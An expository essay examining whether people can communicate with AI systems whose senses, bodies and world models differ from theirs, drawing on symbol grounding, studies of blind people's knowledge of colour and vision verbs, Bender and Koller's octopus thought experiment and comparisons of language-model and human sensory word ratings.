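# Whether people can communicate with an AI whose world model, senses and body differ from theirs

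## The claim that communication needs a shared world model

People communicate with artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in human languages. They type questions to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and give spoken orders to robots. These machines differ from people in what they can sense and do, and probably in how they represent the world. A language model may know lemons only from sentences and pictures. A delivery robot may measure distance with a laser and move on wheels. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long asked whether such different partners can understand each other, and the question became practical once machines began to answer in fluent prose.

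Many researchers think a machine can communicate with people only if it shares their model of the world. They think it needs several senses, and perhaps a humanlike body, to get such a model.

A world model is a system's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the system uses to predict and plan. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, divide it into two parts. One is a set of latent states, which are features of the surroundings that the system must infer because it cannot observe them, such as how much weight a shelf will bear. The other is a transition model, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s turns into state s′ when the system takes action a. Their example is a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. To carry out the request, a robot has to know where the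 cup is, whether it can reach it, how the cup will behave in its grip, what the speaker wants, and what follows if the cup breaks. The claim's other technical term, embodiment, means the body a system has: its sensors, its means of acting, and where these put it in the world.

### Words that lead only to other words

The best-known argument for the claim is Stevan Harnad's in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how a system that manipulates symbols purely by their shapes could mean anything by them. He compared it to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads to more entries. At some point, a word has to connect to what it stands for through perception or action. This connection is called "symbol grounding".

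Harnad also proposed a remedy, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. An object projects onto a sensory surface, such as a retina. The system keeps an analogue copy of the projection, which lets it judge how alike two inputs are. It then reduces the copy to the features that mark a category, which lets it identify the object, and attaches a name to the category. Once a basic set of names is grounded in this way, the rest of the language can be built by combining them. Someone who knows lemons and blue things by sight understands "a blue lemon" without having seen one. The argument therefore requires only that some words be grounded in perception, which is less than people often take from it. Harnad's scheme doesn't specify how many words or which senses.

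He was criticizing the rule-based AI of the time, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. In *Virtual Embodiment*, Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) made the same criticism of neural networks. Systems of that period represented each word by a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in text. They argued that this still defines symbols through other symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text by itself is ungrounded.

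### From text to experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) claim in *Experience Grounds Language* that successful communication in language "relies on a shared experience of the world." They sort language learners into five World Scopes, each wider than the last. The first contains a small annotated corpus, and the second contains the text of the internet. The third adds sights and sounds, the fourth adds a body that acts, and the fifth adds other people.

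"Experience Grounds Language" uses one question to show what each of four scopes of experience adds: is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana? A learner with only a corpus can report little beyond the fact that these are common nouns for things one can hold. A learner with internet text may also find that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how firm they are, how their surfaces feel or how their sizes compare. A learner with hours of video may notice that oranges give way under pressure but still misjudge the force it takes, because people treat baseballs much more roughly. A learner that has handled all three can tell that the orange resembles the baseball in weight and texture, and resembles the banana in having a peel, squashing easily and being good to eat.

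Bisk and colleagues illustrate the social scope with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Somebody has painted the word "BULL" on a fence around a field. A reader has to work out that the writer meant it as a warning, and that the bull is on the far side of the fence.

"Experience Grounds Language" sets a test for each of its upper three scopes. A learner does not count as perceiving if it could succeed at its task without perception, or as embodied if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. It counts as social only if its goals require cooperation with a human.

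All of this is argument without new experiments, and some of it is a forecast from 2020. Bisk and colleagues saw diminishing returns from training on text alone. On LAMBADA, a language-model test designed to capture human intuition, a tenfold increase in model size had raised the score by 8 percentage points and left a quarter of the items unsolved. Six years later, Pezzulo and colleagues, who are very sympathetic to this view, write that it remains unclear whether mostly passive training will ever reach a fundamental limit.

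Although the slogan is about communication, the tests and most of the examples are about how a learner acquires language. A system could in principle learn its words by an inferior route and still use them well enough to be understood.

### Senses and bodies

Kiela and colleagues argue that meaning "must depend on a fusion of multiple (perceptual) modalities", or channels such as sight and hearing, because studies suggest that people represent meaning with the help of perception and movement. They don't think adding pictures to a text model is enough. Pictures have no time dimension, and neither pictures nor recordings let the learner interact with its surroundings, as children do when they learn. In their view, a machine has to bump into walls to know what bumping into a wall means.

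The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. The fact that human meaning rests on the senses does not show that meaning can have no other basis. Kiela and colleagues themselves relax the requirement considerably. They thought a physical robot would need longer than a human lifetime to learn much language with the methods of 2016, so they proposed virtual agents that bump into virtual walls in video games. Such an agent has no skin and never touches a real wall. If its experience is enough, then the pattern of action and consequence matters, rather than human sensation.

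Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a stricter position and built a humanoid robot, Cog, with a torso, two arms, two hands and a movable neck. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," he told MIT News (1994). Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues argued in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998) that humanlike intelligence requires humanlike interaction with the world. They also had practical reasons. People find it natural to approach something with a face, which gives the robot plenty to learn from, and a real body is subject to gravity and friction, which a simulation has to compute. These practical reasons are good ones for building a humanoid, but they have no bearing on whether a machine of another shape would understand less.

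Nor did Cog put the matter to a test. By 1998 it could reach towards something it saw and copy a person's nod or shake of the head, which is a long way from conversation. One incident even points mildly the other way. When the team fitted a new head with completely different mechanics, MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot* reported, the same software simply relearned how to move the eyes. (Brooks has since become a sceptic about general-purpose humanoids, though the doubts in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* concern their safety and how soon they will arrive.)

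Brooks and colleagues also doubt that people have a complete world model, which makes their work awkward to cite for anyone who wants machines to share ours. They describe an experiment in which people copied a display of coloured blocks while the experimenters secretly altered it. The participants noticed only the most drastic changes, because they kept looking back at the display instead of storing the scene. If so, much of what two people in a room have in common is the room itself rather than an internal model of it.

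A better reason to think that bodies matter is that they affect what psychologists call affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible for a particular creature. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that affordances depend on size, strength and skill, so one animal can climb a branch that another cannot. Words like "reachable" or "heavy" would then mean something slightly different to a partner with a different body, even if both partners had perfect knowledge of the branch. Pezzulo and colleagues also point out that humans first learn how the world works and then attach words to what they know, whereas engineers usually start a robot from a language model and then connect its words to the world. But they concede that nobody yet knows which features of the biological route are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that the two routes might lead to similar representations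 of some domains, such as space.

### What partners take for granted

"Grounding" has another meaning that is easily confused with Harnad's. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) distinguishes two uses of the word. People who build language technology use it for linking language to something outside it, such as an image or a database. Cognitive scientists use it for the process by which partners in a conversation build up common ground, which is what they take themselves to share and rely on in speaking. One often occurs without the other. For example, two people who both know what a cup is can still misunderstand each other because each has a different cup in mind.

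Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes common ground as the overlap between conversation partners' world models, including physical facts and what each partner knows and wants. Suppose A and B are sitting by a fire with Fred in view, and A says "he will come". B knows who "he" is because Fred is the obvious candidate for both of them. B answers "we will set off then", and "then" means when Fred arrives, because A has just brought up his arrival. Each utterance relies on the common ground and adds to it. When the partners' versions of the common ground start to differ, they use questions and rephrasings to notice and correct the misunderstanding, a process called repair.

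*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) holds that common ground requires "shared perception of a shared world" along with discussion and negotiation. Taken literally, that would exclude any machine whose senses differ from ours. Worden sets a weaker requirement. He notes that people's versions of the common ground often differ, for instance on who has the higher status, and that they need to match only well enough to keep the conversation going.

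Worden is much more skeptical of language models. He thinks they have only patterns of words, with no world model or common ground, and that this is why they state falsehoods and cannot finish a legal game of chess. He does not test these claims, and his account of human conversation does not depend on them.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask for something similar from an engineering point of view in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They say a machine "thought partner" should understand its user, be understandable to the user, and share with the user a representation of "the world, domain, or task". The "or" matters because sharing a representation of one task is far easier than sharing one of the world. Collins and colleagues also want partners to allow for each other's limits in perception and correct for the resulting mistakes. A machine that knows how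 its user's view differs from its own can compensate for some of the difference, even though the difference remains.

### How much has to be the same

These authors all say that the parties must share something, and they mean quite different things by it. The claim comes in at least four strengths:

1. The parties need the same experiences. They have met the things they talk about through the same kinds of senses and with similar bodies.
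2. They need the same structure of concepts. They may have learned in different ways, but they sort things into the same kinds and see the same likenesses between them.
3. They need the same predictions about the matters under discussion. Their concepts may differ, as when one sailor reads the clouds and another a barometer and both expect a storm.
4. They need only a shared task with feedback. They start out agreeing on little more than a goal, and they can tell whether the last exchange worked.

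Bisk and colleagues' slogan is that communication requires shared experience, and Brooks's humanoid makes sense only if something like that is true. Collins and colleagues ask for shared concepts, at least within a domain. Worden's "well enough" is compatible with sharing little more than predictions. Bisk and colleagues do not keep to their own slogan in one of their examples, where a traveller abroad gets by through pointing at things and miming hunger. That takes some common experience, but far less than a shared upbringing.

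The differences matter because the same evidence can refute one version without refuting another. If a machine that has never tasted anything talks reliably about flavours, that counts strongly against the claim that communication requires shared experience, but it may support the claim that communication requires shared concepts. Failures are harder to interpret. If a machine gets flavours wrong, the cause could be its lack of experience or the text it was trained on.

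### Colour and heat

A hypothetical example shows how much these demands differ. Suppose a person can see colour but not feel heat, and a machine can sense heat but not see colour. They face two objects, one red and one blue, one hot and one cold, and the person asks for the red one. Let p be the share of such pairs in which the red object is the hotter. A machine that always hands over the hotter object is right with probability p, and one that always hands over the cooler object is right with probability 1 − p. The machine's highest possible success rate is the larger of p and 1 − p.

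If colour and heat are unrelated, p is 0.5 and the machine is right half the time. If the red object is the hotter one in 90% of pairs, the machine can read "red" as "hot" and be right 90% of the time. Telling two objects apart takes one bit, and heat then supplies 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits, where H(0.9) is the entropy of a 90:10 chance. A p of 0.1 would work just as well, because the machine could read "red" as "cold". The machine needs a steady link between the two sensations, but they don't have to resemble each other.

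The machine can learn which way the link runs if the person says yes or no after each attempt. If p is 0.9, taking the majority result of three attempts gives the right reading 97% of the time, and taking the majority of five gives it 99% of the time.

The machine's remaining mistakes all occur in pairs where the red object is the cooler one. Nothing in the heat readings distinguishes these pairs, so it hands over the wrong object just as it would the right one. If the game moved to a kitchen where the red things come out of the freezer, its success rate could fall from 90% to 10%. But a person who has watched it succeed nine times out of ten may well have concluded that it knows what red is. People tend to credit machines with more understanding than they have. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that the robot Cog seemed eerily human to visitors when it had very little going on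 inside and was only turning its eyes and head towards a sound.

If the person can correct the machine, they always end up with the red object, even when colour and heat are unrelated, because with only two objects a single "no" tells the machine which one to hand over. The steady link between colour and heat only reduces the number of corrections, from one in every two pairs to one in ten. So a goal and some feedback are enough for this task, even if the person and the machine don't share the same experience of the objects or a concept of red.

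A defender of the stronger versions can fairly reply that the example assumes a shared world model from the start. Both parties already agree that there are two objects, that the objects stay put, that the person wants one of them, and what "no" means. The task is also very simple, and handing over the right object requires less than discussing whether the red is closer to brick or to tomato.

### Bodies that cannot point

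Misunderstandings in ordinary conversation often start with words like "this", "there" and "soon". What these words refer to depends on where and when someone says them, and often on a pointing finger or a glance. Languages also differ in how their speakers describe location. English speakers usually locate things relative to their own bodies, to the left or right, while speakers of some other languages use the points of the compass or the course of a river. A robot that cannot point, and cannot recognize when a person is pointing, will misunderstand much of this language and may not detect its mistakes.

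Two people on the telephone cannot see each other point, so they use descriptions such as "the mug next to the sink". Deaf people converse without sound, blind people converse without sight, and people without arms do not seem to have much trouble using the word "there". If sharing a language required sharing a body, all of these people should have difficulties that nobody observes.

People who think the body is essential reply that callers have years of experience with pointing. Infants learn what words refer to partly by following other people's eyes and hands, and an adult on the telephone can draw on that memory. This may well be true, but it changes the claim to say that a speaker needs a body to learn a language, and possibly not to use one. The Technium's *The Need For a Body* describes a version in which an AI needs a body once, to learn, and can then pass on what it learned to systems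 without one. The post itself favors AI partners that keep their bodies, though it says these need not be humanoid.

The telephone example is only limited evidence about machines, because callers lack one channel but share nearly everything else, including a species, usually a mother tongue, and a lifetime of dealing with the same sorts of objects and people. A machine may lack many of these at once. People who have never been able to see are a simpler case to start with, because they differ from sighted people in a single sense.

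## Blind speakers and the words for colours

People blind from birth freely use words for things they cannot see. John Locke doubted that they could understand these words. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), he thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" described how the flowers felt. Some early educational psychologists agreed and dismissed blind people's talk of colour and light as "verbalism". If they were right, people need sight to understand words like "yellow", and a machine with unfamiliar sensors would be unlikely to understand much of our vocabulary.

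### What a blind child meant by "look"

In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) followed three blind children from the age of 18 months to about five years. After a mild early delay, the children's speech developed much as sighted children's does. To find out what visual words meant to a blind child, Landau and Gleitman gave simple instructions to a blind three-year-old, whom their 1985 book calls Kelli, and to four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

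When told to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged on it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while Kelli kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told "Touch the table but don't look at it", she banged on the table, and she explored its surfaces only after being told that she could now look. Landau and Gleitman concluded that, to all the children, "look" meant exploring with the sense they mainly use to find out about objects. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiments with a blind three-year-old boy and found that he too connected "look" with his hands.

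Kelli had a second meaning for people who can see. Without it, she and her mother would often have misunderstood each other. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to show the back of her trousers, she turned it towards her mother, whichever way she had been facing. To stop her mother seeing something, she put her body in the way. At three, she already understood fairly well how sight works, though she couldn't see. Collins and colleagues want machine partners to allow for a user's different perception in much the same way.

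Kelli could learn more about "look" and "see" from the sentences her mother used them in than from what was within reach when she heard them. In 15 hours of video, Landau and Gleitman found that her mother said both words when there was something within reach to feel, but used almost all her common verbs in the same circumstances. The verbs differed more in the sentences they appeared in. Her mother said "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home", and people say "give a book to Mary" but not "see a book to Mary". Together with whether an object was nearby, such patterns were enough to tell each common verb from all the others. They don't explain how Kelli knew that a body blocks the view, which she presumably worked out from what people said and did when she hid things.

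The evidence comes from very few children, so it establishes what a blind child can learn and says little about how many do.

### Peeking, staring and glowing

There is more evidence from adults. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant rated about two thousand pairs, which took six to eight hours. Another 266 sighted people, recruited online, served as a comparison group. The study measured agreement between groups with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups put the pairs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

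For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with the yardstick at 0.81 and the sighted group's at 0.84. For verbs of giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished verbs for brief looks from verbs for long ones and arranged the light verbs by how intense and steady the light is. The test could detect some differences between the groups, since the blind participants agreed with one another more than the sighted participants did about verbs of touch and sound.

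A sceptic can answer that the blind participants had only noticed which words occur together in other people's speech. Bedny and colleagues reply that similarity ratings also predict how people perform on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird. But someone good at noticing which words occur together might do well on both. Kelli's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because she turned round, held things up and hid them at the right moments.

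### A colour wheel learned from talk

Colour is a harder case than looking, because it has no counterpart in touch or hearing. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) tested 16 students who had been totally blind since infancy, 16 who had lost their sight around age 15 and 16 who could see. The students ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. Marmor analysed the rankings with multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure that places the names on a map so that names judged more different are farther apart.

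All three maps were colour wheels, from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's wheel differed only in swapping two pairs of neighbours, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Most of these participants said they hadn't thought of a rainbow or a colour chart while ranking, and those who had did no better. They reported learning about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for people who can see. Marmor pointed out that ordinary English contains plenty of clues. People speak of a bluish green but not of a bluish yellow, and her dictionary defined yellow as somewhat less red than orange.

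The group map hides a lot of variation. It accounted for 79% of the variance in the sighted participants' rankings but only 44% in the early-blind group's. It accounted for more than half the variance for every sighted participant but for only 7 of the 16 early-blind participants, and for one early-blind participant the figure was 8%. An earlier experiment by Shepard and Cooper with six blind adults found a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones, but no wheel. Saysani used the same kind of scaling in *How the Blind “See” Colour* (2017) and published a further study with two colleagues in 2018. Summing up this line of work, Bedny and colleagues write that some blind adults reproduce the wheel while others depart from it widely. So a person can learn how colours relate to one another without seeing them, but people who can see learn this much more reliably.

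### Knowing a word's relations and recognising its instances

Marmor distinguished two kinds of knowledge about a word. One is knowing how it relates to other words, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. The other is being able to recognise the word's instances, for example by picking out the orange thing from a row of objects. Philosophers call the first kind intension and the second extension. Marmor's early-blind students had a good deal of the first, but she expected that if they suddenly gained sight, they would be unable to point to anything orange.

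Suppose a blind person has learned nine colour names as a perfect, evenly spaced wheel, then gains sight and sees a patch of each colour. They could arrange the patches in a circle by eye, but the names would fit around that circle in 18 ways, because "red" could go on any of the nine patches and the sequence could run in either direction. If a friend pointed out the red patch, two ways would remain, and learning the name of a second patch would leave only one. The person would therefore need to be told two of the names, and could work out the other seven from their places on the wheel.

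A blind person can usually find out what colour something is by asking someone. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts gives the example of a blind person matching a shirt to a pair of trousers, for whom the colours are only an abstract idea. Once someone has said what colour each garment is, the blind person can reason about the match like anyone else. Without that help, they can't tell whether the clothes match, even if they know the colour wheel.

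### Animals sorted by shape, skin and colour

Kim, Elli and Bedny asked which facts about appearance blind people learn. They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and had them sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people put each property into words, by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen descriptions would match.

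| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How uniformly sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because a word like "white" is short and common. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, they can infer that an ostrich has wings and feathers because it is a bird. This works well for shape and fairly well for skin, but it fails for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

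The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Thirty per cent of them thought elephants had fur and half thought hippos did, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot and most blind ones chose the giraffe. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

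Two other explanations remain possible. One is that people seldom mention the colours of animals, even though it would be easy, and Kim and colleagues have no figures on how often they do. The other is Locke's idea that blind people can use a description of shape because they know from touch what "round" is, but have no such experience of "white". Kim and colleagues concede that their data cannot fully rule out his explanation.

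Here too, group averages overstate how closely blind participants agree with sighted ones. When participants ordered animals by size, the two groups' average orders were almost identical, but individual blind participants matched the sighted benchmark only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

### Why a stop sign is red

Blind people know more about colour than the animal experiment suggests, because much of what people know about colour isn't about which thing is which shade. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. The numbers come from *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). Participants named the usual colours of 54 things, and the blind participants agreed with one another far less than the sighted did. Participants also rated,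 from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour, and on this task the two groups reasoned alike. Both thought that two lemons probably match, that two cars may well not, and that two stop signs do, because a stop sign's colour is part of how it works.

The sighted participants were somewhat surer than the blind ones that natural things of the same kind, such as lemons, match in colour, perhaps because they had seen so many. This difference disappeared when the questions were about made-up objects. This is good evidence that both groups were reasoning from the same general ideas about where colours come from, and that the blind participants were not just repeating facts.

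Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, pushed this further. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects would have, such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual. A blind participant's answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. In both groups, the estimates closely followed how useful it would be for the object to be colourful. The two groups often gave different reasons for similar answers. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention. (A text-only version of the language model GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates.)

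Inference and testimony together explain most of this pattern. Blind people can infer whatever follows from knowing what a thing is and what it is for, but they have to be told isolated facts, which don't follow from anything else they know. Most know that school buses are yellow, for instance, and Hauptman and colleagues say they can only have learned this from other people. They are more likely not to know isolated facts, as with the colours of many animals. Bedny and colleagues suggest that blind people are also less likely to learn facts from which little follows. Many do know that strawberries are red, but they can't infer anything else useful about strawberries from it. Knowing whether somebody is staring or peeking, however, lets them infer a lot about what that person knows. Blind people may learn what such verbs mean from ordinary remarks. Anyone who hears a friend complain of being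 stared at all through lunch can infer that staring may last that long.

### Is talk enough, or only one sense to spare?

These results may mean that people can communicate about a thing as long as they have learned the same structure of concepts, and that talk is enough to teach it. Colour is the best evidence for this, since the blind participants could not have learned the colour wheel, or the difference between lemons and cars, through another sense. Blind people even seem to learn, to some extent, associations that people seldom put into words. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. In Saysani's *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), blind people matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that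 they did not distinguish red from green.

Blind and sighted speakers also don't seem to need the same thing in their heads. Caramazza and his colleagues scanned the brains of blind and sighted volunteers as they answered questions about colours. According to Harvard (2019), "red" activated the same brain areas as "justice" in people born blind. Caramazza adds in Medical Xpress (2019) that someone talking to a blind person without knowing they are blind "would never suspect that their experience of red is different". That is an impression, however. The adult studies question blind and sighted people separately and compare their answers. None of them has a blind and a sighted person solve a problem together by talking, which would directly test whether they communicate.

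The other reading is that blindness removes very little. Blind people have hands, ears, a human body and a lifetime among other people, so their success may show only that people can do without one sense. Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984), in *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, found that a two-year-old blind from birth could find new routes between objects in a new layout after walking certain paths between them. She had learned about space by moving through it, so she could mean much the same by words like "behind" as a sighted child does. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties like shape and size "remappable", because people can learn them by touch instead of sight.

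A 2025 experiment with silent gestures, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, also supports the second reading. Blind participants gestured as readily as sighted ones for things people handle, but less readily for animals and things too large to handle. Their concepts broadly matched those of sighted people but differed in details that depend on what each group can see or feel.

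Colour cannot be remapped to touch, which favours the first reading, though less than it seems to. The blind participants used what they already knew about children and the purpose of books to work out that a fairy-tale book is colourful, and they had not learned all of that from talk. Talk added colour to a world model that was already largely complete. The results therefore refute the claim that both parties must have experienced everything they discuss through the same senses. They are compatible with Harnad's weaker claim that some words must be grounded in perception, since a blind person still has many other words grounded that way to build on.

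Deafblind people are a harder test, because they lack both of the senses through which most people learn language. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English from words spelled into her hand, and later wrote books. But she also had touch, smell, a body, a devoted teacher and 19 months of sight and hearing. No human speaker has ever had only language to learn from, so studies of people cannot settle how much a speaker could learn from language alone.

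## Language models and the words for smells, textures and actions

A language model trained only on text comes close to being such a speaker. It has read a great deal about coffee, sandpaper and kneading dough but has never smelled, touched or kneaded anything. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that such a model cannot learn what words mean. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts how the argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

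### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey or get done. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression a speaker can use to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

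A listener interprets an expression in two steps. They recall its conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, and then work out the intent from what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning helps little, and the person has to realise that the photographer wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat.

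In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and may guess that they are roughly interchangeable. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A, posing as B.

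Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to sound like B. Then A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks B for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with praise, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, since she assumes that whoever writes English to her means something by it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

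They draw two conclusions from this story. The first is that the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to, so if somebody put a coconut and a rope in front of it, it couldn't tell which was which. The second is that its replies will sooner or later reveal that it doesn't understand them.

Bender and Koller's prediction about the octopus's replies has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people always have new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. That is true of a system that only stores replies, but one that learns regularities can also answer new questions.

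The conclusion about reference depends on a single premise, that the messages carry no information about the things they refer to. Bender and Koller therefore say it makes no difference how much text a learner gets, since more messages without that information would still provide none. But if each message carries even a little, the amount matters a lot, and a language model is trained on vastly more text than two castaways would exchange.

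Bender and Koller's own example from programming casts doubt on this premise. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without showing it what programs do when they run. Bender and Koller think the model could not work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner might learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and they count that as partial grounding.

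I don't see why a developer would have to do this if the model can learn from the text itself that tests and programs go together.

Ordinary prose also contains many passages that work like unit tests. For example, a novel may describe someone sniffing the milk, pulling a face and pouring it down the sink, which pairs a smell with what people do about it.

### What writers leave in the text

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues more generally that a model can pick up an "imprint" of the world from its training text without perceiving anything itself. The people who wrote that text could see, smell and handle things, and what they perceived shaped what they wrote.

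Some of the imprint is easy to measure. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue that make the colour on a screen. GPT-3 then gave good numbers for colour names it had not seen paired with any. GPT-3 was in much the same position as a blind person who knows the colour wheel and then gains sight. It had already learned from text how the colours relate to one another, and it learned from the examples how to match them to something outside the text.

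The right structure is still not enough for reference, because the same structure can fit many things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* adds two conditions. A causal chain must run from the thing to the word, and there must be a standard by which the system can get the thing wrong. The chain may run through other people, and a language model adds one more link to it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but we can talk about it because word of it reached us, through other people, from those who had.

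The standard can come from training on human feedback. Developers have people rank a model's answers, partly by truthfulness. They then train a second network to predict these rankings and adjust the model so that its answers rank highly. After that, a false answer fails at something the model was trained for, even if it is a very likely string of words.

The weak point here is the rater, who can reward the true answer about the smell of ammonia over a false one only if they know the smell or look it up, probably in another text. Otherwise they will reward whatever sounds right. The reply is also narrower than Bender and Koller's argument. It addresses whether a model's word "coffee" is about coffee and explicitly leaves aside whether the model understands anything, whereas Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker intends.

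*The Vector Grounding Problem* also implies that a network that learns only to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, would not refer to anything, because nothing in its training sets a standard of truth. A text-only model trained with human feedback would. On this view, pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they may still add information. The paper illustrates this with an imagined brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained on the recordings would only be predicting the next few seconds, much as a language model predicts the next word, but the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

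If the difference is one of degree, then the interesting question is how much of each sense and skill gets into text.

### How flowers smell, according to GPT-4

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Six measured how strongly people experience the meaning through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head.

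Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. For each scale, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Action scales (of 5) |
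|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On touch, GPT-4's answers matched individual people's answers better than people's answers matched one another's. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a model that gives typical answers will match most people better than two people with their own quirks match each other. But GPT-4 was evidently good at giving the typical answer, even though it has never had a sense of touch. It did much worse on hearing than on any other sense.

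Xu and colleagues also looked at which words the ratings placed close together. Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses, even if all three have a strong smell. For the two GPT models, the arrangement by senses was only slightly less humanlike than the arrangement by non-sensory scales, but the arrangement by actions was much less humanlike. For the two Google models, the arrangements by senses and by actions were about equally bad. The poor results for actions may arise because writers seldom spell out which muscles they use, or because people need to have done an action to rate it as others do, but the study's results can't show which explanation is right.

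The effect of training on images is also uncertain. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch and ease of imagining. The strength of that correlation explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement, and about 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM 2. But the companies also changed much else between these models and published little about those changes.

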